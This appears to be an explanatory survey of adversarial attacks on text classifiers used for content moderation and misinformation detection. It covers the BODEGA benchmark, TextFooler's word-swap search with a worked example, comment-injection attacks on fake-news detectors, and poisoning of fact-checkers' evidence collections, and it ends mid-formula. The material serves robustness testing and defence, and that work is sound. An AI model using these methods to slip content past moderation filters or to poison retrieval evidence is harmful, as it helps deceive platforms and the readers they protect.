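# Finding adversarial text examples: the tools, and what they show about text classifiers

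## Text classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into classes fixed in advance, such as praise or complaint for a film review, business or sport for a news story, and credible or not credible for a social media post. Large platforms use classifiers to moderate what people publish. Some use them only to pick out posts for a human moderator, while others let them act alone, as Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion noted in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). When a filter blocks a post, its author has good reason to reword it and try again. Some rewordings get through even though a reader would judge them exactly as before. These are called adversarial examples, and people who build classifiers search for them to learn how easily a hostile author could find them. Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, a public benchmark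 for this search on misinformation classifiers.

### From text to label

Before a classifier checks a single sentence for propaganda, a tokeniser cuts the sentence into tokens, which are whole common words and fragments of rarer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The standard lower-case English vocabulary in *BAE* (2020), a paper on a word-replacing attack, has 30,522 entries. The tokeniser splits a word missing from the vocabulary into several fragments, so a typo that a person barely notices can give the classifier quite a different input.

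The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, combines these lists into one that stands for the whole text, and computes from it a raw score for each class. A function called softmax converts the raw scores $z_0$ (no propaganda) and $z_1$ (propaganda) into probabilities:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}, \qquad p_0 = 1 - p_1$$

Finally, the program compares $p_1$ with a threshold, usually 0.5, and outputs the label "propaganda" if $p_1$ is higher. If there are more than two classes, it outputs the one with the highest probability.

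Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases another. In a spam filter, a lower threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, as Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The label also leaves out how far the score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, texts that score 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, though changing one word may be enough to change the label of the first.

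Models of this kind also have a maximum input length, and words beyond it have no effect on the label. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), the limit was 256 tokens for film reviews and 128 for news items.

### The kinds of classifier

The smallest model in the misinformation tests is a BiLSTM, a bidirectional long short-term memory network. It reads the tokens one at a time, once forwards and once backwards, updating a running summary in each direction, and then joins the two final summaries. The BODEGA version has about a million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It is trained from scratch, so it learns English only from the training texts for a single task.

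Google released BERT in 2018, already trained on a large body of text. Its developers hid words in the text and trained it to predict them from the surrounding words, which makes it a masked language model. To make a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues the training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The common "base" version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Przybyła and colleagues compared the two designs by F-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when a classifier misses non-credible texts and when it flags credible ones. BERT scored higher on all four of their tasks, including fact-checking (0.94 against 0.75) and spotting propaganda (0.64 against 0.49).

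DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to reproduce BERT's behaviour, and RoBERTa is a BERT variant with an improved training process. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tested all three in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. The organisers of InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition to attack misinformation classifiers, hardened their RoBERTa beforehand by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). Its results therefore don't describe RoBERTa as most people would deploy it.

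Generative models, which produce text by predicting the next token, can also be fine-tuned as classifiers. BODEGA includes Google's Gemma in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The extra size adds surprisingly little accuracy. The larger Gemma scored 0.97 on fact-checking and 0.68 on propaganda, but only 0.72 on rumours, below BERT's 0.75.

A language model can also classify text without further training. The operator writes a prompt that describes the classes and asks which one fits, and the model answers with a word. A method called PromptAttack prompts a language model to alter a text so that the same model will misclassify it. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, point out that this method does not apply to content filters, because the attacker cannot reach the model directly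 and the model may not be generative.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a text altered so that its correct label stays the same but the classifier's answer changes. Write $y(x)$ for the correct label of a text $x$ and $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives it. An altered text $x'$ is then an adversarial example if

$$y(x') = y(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

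Anyone with access to the classifier can check the second condition by submitting the text. The first needs a reader, and a program that tries hundreds of variants cannot stop to ask one each time. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the attack TextFooler, therefore put a computable substitute in its place:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

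Here $F$ is the classifier, $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a program that rates the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest rating the tester will accept. A text can satisfy this formula and still fail the definition, because a high similarity rating does not guarantee that a reader would keep the label. Jin and colleagues also said that people who check the output should give it the same label as before, find its meaning unchanged, and find its language fluent and grammatical. The definition requires only the first of these, so a clumsy, misspelled post can be an adversarial example if it still deserves to be blocked.

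Przybyła and colleagues give an example from their propaganda test, a sentence that opens with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and insists that the Trump administration has been nothing but firm with Russia. A BiLSTM correctly labelled it propaganda, with a probability of 94.76%. The attack from *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which takes replacement words from BERT, tried 26 reformulations until one worked. The successful one replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the BiLSTM changed its label to no propaganda, with a probability of 54.65%.

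The edit shifts the sense slightly, because the judgement is no longer said to hold despite the supposed hysteria. But the loaded word, "hysteria", is still there, and a reader who called the first version propaganda would surely say the same of the second. Changing a preposition cut the classifier's probability of propaganda by about half, to 45.35%. The margin was thin. A threshold of 0.45 would still have caught the sentence, although the attack would then have kept searching for a better word.

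### From spam to images to text

Spammers were writing adversarial examples by hand before the term existed. Early statistical filters used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. Spammers learned to break up incriminating words with punctuation and to insert innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer gains if a message gets through but loses something with each change to it. The spammer's best move is the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, provided that the loss is smaller than the gain. These losses keep the message recognisable, since a spammer gains nothing from an email too mangled to sell the product.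 Lowd and Meek then measured how many added words it took to fool filters they had trained on messages from Hotmail users. An attacker who could send test messages needed to add only 30 words to get half of the blocked spam through. Without test messages, 150 well-chosen words or fewer were enough. Adding random dictionary words made spam less likely to get through, probably because so much spam already contained them.

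The term itself comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ to the pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

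where $m$ is the number of pixel values. They found such changes for every image they tried, and a viewer could hardly see them. Chance damage does not have this effect. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the figures barely readable left about half of them correctly classified, while the far fainter computed changes defeated the network every time. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run.

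That method does not transfer directly to text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. When the mathematics that guides the search on images is applied to the lists of numbers that represent words, it tends to end at a point between words that corresponds to no text. Most attacks therefore try replacing whole words. A 43-word news item and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 1.3 million single-word substitutions, and more than 800 billion if two words may change.

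An edit to a text also cannot be invisible in the way that faint image noise is, because a reader can see that a letter or a word is different. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* therefore allows changes that people may notice, provided they do not affect people's judgement. Even this standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because a tiny edit can alter what a text asserts. In one of the BODEGA tests, an attack changed the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987. This made a true claim false, so a classifier would be correct to change its answer.

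Researchers had begun attacking neural text classifiers by 2017, when Liang and colleagues altered words and phrases in texts. Other early methods misspelled or deleted words. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such edits produced unnatural sentences, and that almost nobody had yet attacked BERT as a text classifier. Their attack replaced words with close synonyms and cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86% to 11.5%.

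### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from eight public datasets. Four are general tests of topic or sentiment classification, and the other four belong to BODEGA.

| Test set | What the classifier decides | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news item: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 |
| MR | Whether a short film review is positive or negative | 20 |
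| SST-2 | The same, for review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 20 |
| IMDB | The same, for full-length film reviews | 215 |
| Hyperpartisan news | Whether an article comes from a strongly partisan source | 314 |
| Propaganda | Whether a sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique | 22 |
| Fact-checking | Whether Wikipedia passages support or refute a claim | 47 |
| Rumours | Whether a Twitter thread starts from a rumour | 146 |

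The lengths for the BODEGA tasks come from Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Lengths for the general sets vary with how each team prepared its copy. Xu and colleagues report 32 words for MR, and *VertAttack* (2024) reports 38 for AG News. The InCrediblAE competition added a fifth misinformation task, tweets about COVID-19, which average 43 words. Because attacks are slow, testers usually use a sample of up to 1,000 texts from a general set and around 400 from each BODEGA task.

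The length of the text affects how to interpret a result. One changed word is nearly 5% of a typical propaganda sentence but about 0.3% of a typical partisan article, so the same edit is far easier to hide in the article.

An adversarial example has to leave the correct label unchanged, so it also matters what the labels record. In the hyperpartisan task, journalists rated whole outlets for bias, and every article gets its outlet's rating, whatever the article says. Strictly speaking, then, no rewording could make the label wrong. The classifier also cannot look anything up, so it has only the style of the writing to go on.

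For the propaganda task, professional annotators marked 14 techniques, including name-calling and flag-waving, in 371 newspaper articles. BODEGA splits the articles into sentences and counts a sentence as propaganda if any marked passage overlaps it. A propaganda sentence may well be true, and so may a rumour, which in these data means a report that spreads without a reliable source. Only the fact-checking task concerns truth, and it tests only whether the supplied passages support the claim. BODEGA leaves out claims that the evidence cannot settle.

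The rumour threads come from six events. The test threads all concern one of them, the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which the training threads do not cover. Even without adversarial changes, the classifier therefore has to label threads about an unfamiliar event.

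## Fixing the terms of a test: the attacker and the measure of success

Besides a classifier and a set of texts, a tester must choose what the imagined attacker knows, wants and can alter, and how to count successes. These choices can affect the result more than the classifier does. DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words, changed the BiLSTM's answer on 24% of BODEGA's rumour threads, and BERT's on 23%. But when Przybyła and colleagues ran the same attack only on threads that the BiLSTM had correctly flagged as rumours, it succeeded on 91%.

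Researchers call the classifier under test the victim. A query is a single submission of a text to the victim. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples against a given victim, usually by sending one query after another.

### What the attacker sees

A white-box attacker has a full copy of the model and can calculate its gradient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives how fast the model's error would grow if that number rose slightly. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, describe the typical white-box attack as a series of edits in the direction that raises the error fastest. HotFlip, for example, uses the gradient to choose which character to swap.

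A black-box attacker sees only the victim's answers, and can do much more with a score than with just a label. Suppose that replacing one word lowers the probability of propaganda from 0.95 to 0.80. An attacker who sees the score keeps the change and looks for another. An attacker who sees only the label gets "propaganda" both times and cannot tell whether the edit helped. Seven of the eight attacks in BODEGA use the score. The exception, SCPN, paraphrases whole sentences without feedback and submits about 12 versions of each text.

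Papers use these names differently. Alsmadi and colleagues call an attack black-box if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while Fazla and colleagues call an attack grey-box if it uses the model's output probabilities. Before comparing two "black-box" results, it is worth checking whether both attacks used these probabilities.

An attacker who has no access to the victim while preparing an attack can train a substitute, known as a surrogate, on similar data. The attacker has full knowledge of the surrogate and can query it without limit, then submits the texts that worked to the real victim. This succeeds to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, tested it with fake comments designed to mislead fake-news detectors. On the surrogate, their comments succeeded 98% of the time with one dataset and 97% with another. On five detectors that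 the attack had not seen, the rate ranged from 76% to 96%. A rival method, which adds a fixed phrase to each comment, fell from about 94% on the surrogate to 77% on other detectors. The surrogate and the victims had learnt from the same training data, which favoured the attacker. Le and colleagues justify this by arguing that reliably labelled fake news is scarce, so different developers will tend to use the same public collections.

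Przybyła and colleagues argue that someone attacking a social network's filter has partial knowledge of the model behind it. Platforms rarely publish their models and update them often, which rules out white-box access, but most developers build on the same few language models, so an attacker still knows something about the design. BODEGA therefore uses a grey-box setting, in which the attacker gets a general description of the victim model's design, the training and test data, and a score for any text submitted.

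The score is the least realistic part of a grey-box test. In later work on attacks that use language models, Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that a user would typically see only a decision such as "rejected". They kept the score so that a platform can run the attack on its own classifier but an outsider cannot directly use the attack against the platform. A grey-box test is therefore a good way for owners to find weaknesses, but it probably overstates how easily an outsider would find them.

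### Any change of answer, or a useful one

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the victim's answer at all, while a targeted attack must produce a particular answer. In BODEGA, targeted attacks start from non-credible text that the victim has correctly flagged, and try to get it classified as credible. With only two classes, an answer can change in only one way, so the two kinds of attack differ in which texts they start from. Untargeted attacks also start from credible texts and from texts the victim has misjudged. Changing the answer on a misjudged text counts as a success but corrects the victim's mistake, which doesn't help someone spreading false news.

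The table gives the highest BODEGA score among the eight attacks, with untargeted results first and targeted results second. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an attack changes more of the classifier's answers and alters the text less.

| Victim | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
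| BERT | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.44 |

Targeted attacks did much better on rumours and at least as well on propaganda. They did worse on fact-checking, and on partisan news against every victim except Gemma 2B. Class balance probably explains much of this. Non-credible texts make up 33% of the rumour data and 29% of the propaganda data, but about half of the other two sets. A classifier trained mostly on credible text is likely to need less change to a text before labelling it credible. An untargeted test can badly overstate how robust such a filter is, as the DeepWordBug figures show.

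Against the BiLSTM on propaganda, the best untargeted attack used 782 queries per text and the best targeted one used only 50, but these were different attacks. The best untargeted attack was Genetic, which breeds new variants from the most promising earlier ones, and it scored just 0.01 higher than BERT-ATTACK. BERT-ATTACK scored highest in the targeted test, and it used about as many queries there (50) as in the untargeted test (61).

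### Which text the attacker can change

In BODEGA, the attacker may alter any part of the victim classifier's input. This is realistic for a news article or a propaganda sentence, because the attacker wrote all of it. But a rumour thread also contains other people's replies, and a fact-checking input contains passages from Wikipedia. Przybyła and colleagues argue that an attacker can post replies from anonymous accounts, and that vandals and hoaxers have long altered Wikipedia. The argument is weaker for replies than for Wikipedia, because an anonymous account can add a reply but cannot reword someone else's.

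Le and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which the attacker only adds comments. Some fake-news detectors read an article together with the comments below it, because readers' reactions help identify false stories. Anyone can post a comment, even under someone else's article. The article does not change, so its correct label stays the same.

Their program, MALCOM, generates comments word by word. In training, one component steers it towards comments that resemble real ones and suit the headline, and another towards comments that make the surrogate give the label the attacker wants. That label may be "real" for a false story or "fake" for a true one. The success rates above come from the easiest case, a new article with no comments. When articles already had up to 20 comments, MALCOM still succeeded against the surrogate at least 80% of the time if it added 40% as many comments,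 such as 8 to an existing 20.

A much cruder method, copying a real comment from a related article that carried the desired label, still fooled the five unseen detectors between 64% and 82% of the time. So much of the weakness seems to come from how heavily these detectors weight comments, rather than from the quality of the generated ones. The detectors were also not very accurate before the attack, with F-scores of 0.78 at best.

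Automatic fact-checkers are also vulnerable through the documents they search for evidence. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) planted false evidence in two such collections. Their system retrieves the sentences closest in meaning to a claim, and a DeBERTa classifier then reads the claim with those sentences and gives a verdict. For every claim in the training data, a language model wrote five confident sentences that pointed to a wrong verdict. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay sick leave to contractors and seasonal workers during the pandemic. One of the sentences planted against it said that internal audits had found no record of such a campaign.

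| | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | 3 | 6 |
| Training claims | 1,612 | 10,065 |
| Planted sentences | 8,060 | 50,325 |
| Share of the evidence collection | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| F-score before and after, smaller retriever | 0.556, 0.519 | 0.271, 0.140 |
| F-score before and after, larger retriever | 0.574, 0.533 | 0.266, 0.133 |

The F-scores are averages over five training runs. On LIAR-RAW, the planted evidence halved an F-score that was already low. Qazi and colleagues attribute the severity partly to the six verdicts, which run from "pants on fire" to "true", because a shift to the neighbouring verdict is enough to cause an error. On RAWFC the loss was about 0.04, roughly the size of the variation between runs. The paper's most striking figures, a relative loss of 46.9% and a 35.2% share of planted sentences among those retrieved, both come from a single run of the worst-affected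 set-up.

The planted sentences went only into the training evidence. For the final test, the system retrieved evidence from a clean collection, so the damage came from what DeBERTa had learnt. The experiment did not test what would happen if someone planted evidence about a particular claim in a system already in use. The attack also falls outside the strict definition of an adversarial example, because nobody altered the text being judged. But it is cheap to carry out. Qazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could insert material into widely used collections, including snapshots of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

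They also built a filter, GLAD, which takes 20 retrieved sentences and discards the 10 that fit worst with the rest in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences and recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F-score on LIAR-RAW. RAGDefender, an existing filter, removed only 27% to 38%. However, the language model had no information about GLAD when it generated the planted sentences, and an attacker who knew about the filter could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

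### How many queries

Przybyła and colleagues set no limit on queries in BODEGA, where the Genetic attack averaged 887 queries per propaganda sentence and 1,741 per partisan article. A real platform would probably block an account long before that. Platforms do not disclose their limits, so in their work with language models, Przybyła and colleagues relied on the help pages of services that schedule posts. They estimated that a user can submit between 10 and 100 posts a day, and therefore limited each attack to 50 queries per text.

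Such a budget rules out some attacks on long texts altogether. BERT-ATTACK begins by hiding each word in turn and recording how far the victim's score falls, to find the words most worth replacing. By Przybyła and colleagues' count the news articles average 709 words, so this first step takes 709 queries:

$$\frac{709}{50} \approx 14.2$$

That is more than 14 times the budget, before the attack has tried any replacements. At 50 posts a day, this step would take 15 days. Under the limit, BERT-ATTACK did not fool the victim on any news article, though attacks that take their rewordings from a language model sometimes did. By contrast, the first step on a 24-word propaganda sentence leaves 26 queries for trying replacements.

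A daily limit slows attackers down but doesn't strictly cap what they can do. Someone with ten accounts has ten times the budget, and someone with a good surrogate may need only one query per text. Przybyła and colleagues also point to attackers who learn which edits tend to work from earlier attempts on the same victim. It makes sense to run a test twice, once with a budget that matches the service and once without a limit, to see what a patient attacker might find.

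### Counting successes

Suppose a victim classifier labels 80 of 100 texts correctly. An untargeted attack changes its label on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 it got wrong. The usual measures of success give quite different figures for this attack.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example | 60 / 80 = 75% |
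| Confusion score | Share of all attacked texts whose predicted class changes | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | Share of all texts that the victim labels correctly both before and after the attack | 20 / 100 = 20% |

Accuracy under attack follows from the success rate $S$ and the ordinary accuracy $A$:

$$A_{\text{attack}} = A \times (1 - S) = 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

The same formula can be used to calculate the success rate from the accuracy before and after an attack. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86% to 11.5%, a success rate of about 87%. The success rate equals the confusion score in a targeted test, because the victim has classified every text correctly, but the two can differ in an untargeted test, although Fazla and colleagues use the names interchangeably. These measures all depend on the attack used. Two others, κ and ρ, describe how a classifier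 responds to single-word replacements and are best explained with the method that computes them.

The fourth common measure is queries per example. BODEGA averages this over all texts, including those on which the attack fails, so an attack that stops early appears to need few queries. On the propaganda task, DeepWordBug used 27 queries per text and BERT-ATTACK used 76, but DeepWordBug changed the classifier's answer on only 26% of the texts, against 72% for BERT-ATTACK. Dividing queries by successes gives about 105 queries per successful example for both, and more than 1,000 for Genetic.

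### The BODEGA score

A confusion score can be high even if the altered texts are worthless. SCPN changed the victims' answers on 82% of partisan articles, but hardly anything of the originals survived its paraphrasing. To take account of this, Przybyła and colleagues multiply three numbers for each text $x$ and its altered version $x'$:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con}(x, x') \times \text{Sem}(x, x') \times \text{Char}(x, x')$$

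$\text{Con}$ is 1 if the victim's answer changes and 0 if it does not. $\text{Sem}$ is a rating from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two sentences match in meaning, where 1 means identical text and 0 means no similarity. For longer texts, the program pairs the sentences of the two versions and averages their ratings, so one false sentence in a long article lowers $\text{Sem}$ very little.

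$\text{Char}$ compares spelling. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that one must add, remove or replace to turn one text into the other:

$$\text{Char}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts in characters. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes 6 such steps. The propaganda sentence about the Trump administration has 131 characters, so its altered version gets $1 - 6/131 \approx 0.95$.

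The score for an attack is the average over all attacked texts, with zeros for the failures. Suppose that an attack changes 97% of the answers, and that its successful examples average 0.86 for meaning and 0.98 for characters. Multiplying gives a good estimate of the score:

$$0.97 \times 0.86 \times 0.98 \approx 0.82$$

It is only an estimate because the average of a set of products generally differs from the product of the averages. Take two successful examples, one scoring 0.9 on both kinds of similarity and the other 0.1 on both. Each similarity averages 0.5, and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. But the two products are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. If $c$ is the confusion score, and $m$ and $h$ are the meaning and character scores of the successful examples, the exact relation is

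$$\text{average BODEGA} = c \times \big(\bar{m}\,\bar{h} + \text{cov}(m,h)\big)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when texts that score high on one similarity also tend to score high on the other.

The covariance hardly matters for attacks that make small, similar edits to every text. For Fazla and colleagues' attack on BERT in the partisan news task, the averages are 1.00, 0.86 and 0.97. Their product is 0.83, and the published score is 0.84. The gap is much wider for TREPAT-simple, which submits a language model's rewrites whole, some of them light and others drastic. Its averages against Gemma 7B on propaganda multiply to 0.11, but its published score is 0.16. A mismatch between the product of the averages and the published score is therefore not necessarily an error.

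Attacks with similar scores can also behave differently. On partisan news, BAE scored 0.36 and PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary, scored 0.37. PWWS changed 79% of the answers and BAE 60%, but PWWS kept less of the meaning (0.48, against 0.61 for BAE). The overview of the InCrediblAE competition by Przybyła and colleagues therefore reports the three parts of the score and the number of queries as well as the total.

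### How a similarity threshold changes the result

Most other studies require a minimum similarity, as TextFooler's formula does with $\epsilon$. BODEGA sets no minimum because Przybyła and colleagues saw no sound way to choose one, especially for something as subtle as credibility. For example, it is hard to say how many words of a genuine news story an attacker can swap before the story stops being credible.

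The choice has a large effect. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports tests of TextFooler with stricter thresholds against victims given extra training on artificially varied texts. Its success rate fell from 84.99% to 16.11% in one case and from 90.47% to 13.74% in another. The extra training caused some of that fall, but the stricter thresholds alone had already lowered the rate significantly. BAE's success rate dropped almost to zero when each new word needed a similarity above 0.5 to the old one and the whole text had to score above 0.936. Few of the words BERT proposed met both conditions.

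*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) explicitly treats the similarity threshold as an adjustable setting. In its attack, one language model writes the altered text and another rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. A higher threshold keeps successful examples closer to the original, but the attack finds fewer of them because it has a limited number of rounds.

One way to choose a similarity threshold is to ask people whether altered passages keep their meaning. The judges in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) agreed on average that they did at a threshold of 0.98. That figure applies to the BERT-based program that computed the similarity, and 0.98 from another program may allow more or less change in meaning. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states both the threshold and the program. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial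 Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting the automatic success rate together with a "real" one that counts only examples human annotators accept as having the same meaning. For a perfect attack, the two rates would be almost equal.

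## Replacing words: the main toolkits and how they search

Most word-replacement attacks are available as free software, so testers rarely have to program one. The two main packages are TextAttack and OpenAttack. Both connect to a classifier, run a published attack against it and report how often the attack succeeded, how many queries it used and how much it altered the texts.

### The two toolkits

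Researchers used to publish each attack with its own code, data and victims, which made fair comparisons difficult. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, brought 16 attacks into one Python framework, along with 82 trained models to try them on. They call each ready-made attack a recipe. This command runs the TextFooler recipe on 100 film reviews, with one of the package's own BERT classifiers as the victim:

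```
textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100
```

To test a different classifier, the tester writes a short function that takes a list of texts and returns a score for each class.

In *OpenAttack*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) presented a second toolkit, which had 15 attacks. They said that, unlike TextAttack, it could paraphrase whole sentences, attack Chinese text and spread the work over several processes. Only the first difference remains, because TextAttack has supported Chinese since version 0.3.9, according to its *Releases* page, and can now divide an attack among several graphics processors. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which presents a similar tool for Tibetan, describes the two toolkits as similar in function, with a stricter design in TextAttack and a more flexible one in OpenAttack.

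TextAttack is the better maintained, although its developers still describe it as "alpha" software. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, showed 72 open issues and no change to the code since July 2024. Work has since resumed. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, verified version 0.3.11 on 14 August 2026, and the documentation includes a benchmark from two days earlier.

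In a copy of OpenAttack's code from May 2024, most files had last changed about two years earlier. Its package page lists version 2.1.1, built with Python 3.9, so a tester may need older versions of the libraries it depends on. OpenAttack is still the natural choice for comparing results with the BODEGA benchmark, because Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA on it.

### The four parts of an attack

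Morris and colleagues describe every attack as a combination of four parts.

| Part | What it settles | TextFooler's choice | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which answers from the victim count as success | Any wrong label | One particular label |
| Constraints | Which altered texts are acceptable | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence | A maximum number of changed words |
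| Transformation | Which alterations to try | Words with similar vectors | Dictionary synonyms, suggestions from a masked language model |
| Search | In what order to try them, and which to keep | Most important words first | Several versions at once |

A tester can exchange one part and keep the rest. With a different goal, for instance, TextFooler becomes an attack on translation programs.

The division also helps in interpreting results, because a higher success rate may come from a better search or just from looser constraints. All the recipes leave common words such as "the" unchanged. TextFooler's recipe adds three more constraints, while the recipe for PWWS, which uses dictionary synonyms, adds none. TextAttack's developers therefore advise giving recipes the same constraints before comparing them. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), their benchmark of search algorithms, holds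 constant either the set of possible replacements or the amount of searching.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler first measures how much each word matters to the victim. It deletes the words one at a time and submits each shortened text. If $p_y(x)$ is the victim's probability for its original label $y$, the importance of word $i$ is

$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that word.

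The attack then goes through the words, starting with the most important. For each word, it looks up replacements in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use words. Ordinary vectors put opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" close together because such words appear in similar sentences. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which their developers adjusted to bring synonyms closer and push opposites apart.

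Next come the filters. TextFooler discards any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. It also discards candidates that change the whole sentence too much. To check this, a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns both versions of the sentence into vectors, $u$ and $v$, and the attack computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

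A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

TextFooler submits the surviving versions to the victim model. If any of them change the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the original label's probability the most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace.

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "Corrupt officials secretly buried the shocking report" a 0.91 probability of being propaganda. The scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word except "the", one at a time, gives the following ranking.

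| Deleted word | Probability of propaganda | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| shocking | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| corrupt | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| buried | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| secretly | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| report | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| officials | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "shocking". Of the four nearest words, "shock" fails the part-of-speech check because it is a noun, and "electrifying" lowers the sentence similarity below the minimum. "Appalling" lowers the probability to 0.85 and "startling" lowers it to 0.66. Neither changes the label, so the attack keeps "startling" and moves on to "corrupt". Replacing it with "dishonest" lowers the probability to 0.57, "crooked" to 0.47 and "unscrupulous" to 0.44. Both "crooked" and "unscrupulous" change the label. "Crooked" keeps the sentence closer to the original, with a similarity of 0.93 against 0.90, so the attack returns "Crooked officials secretly buried the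 startling report".

This took 12 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and five for the replacements. This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. "Crooked" might have been enough even with "shocking" left in, but TextFooler does not check, so it can change more words than necessary.

In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler reversed a BERT classifier's prediction by replacing one word. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% probability.

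Przybyła and colleagues point out that in the 2019 tests by Jin and colleagues, a fake-news classifier resisted TextFooler significantly better than the topic and sentiment classifiers did. In BODEGA, however, TextFooler changed 77% of decisions on partisan news articles, more than on any of the other three tasks. The resistance in 2019 may therefore have come from the particular dataset, and it is not a reason to assume that fake-news classifiers are safer than others.

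### Where the replacement words come from

PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. It decides which word to replace first by combining each word's importance with the effect of its best synonym, so it has to try synonyms for every word before making its first replacement. This is probably why it used the most queries of any attack on BODEGA's partisan articles, at 2,052 per article. WordNet's synonyms don't depend on the surrounding sentence, so some of them fit badly.

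BERT-ATTACK and BAE take replacements from BERT, which proposes words that fit the context. *BERT-ATTACK* describes this as turning BERT against classifiers built from it, though the attack also works on classifiers with other designs. But a word can fit a sentence without keeping the original word's meaning. For example, "brilliant" and "dull" both fit in "the film was ___".

If the tokeniser has split a word into fragments, BERT-ATTACK can combine BERT's suggestions for each fragment. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 48 suggestions for each of three fragments, there are

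$$48^3 = 110{,}592$$

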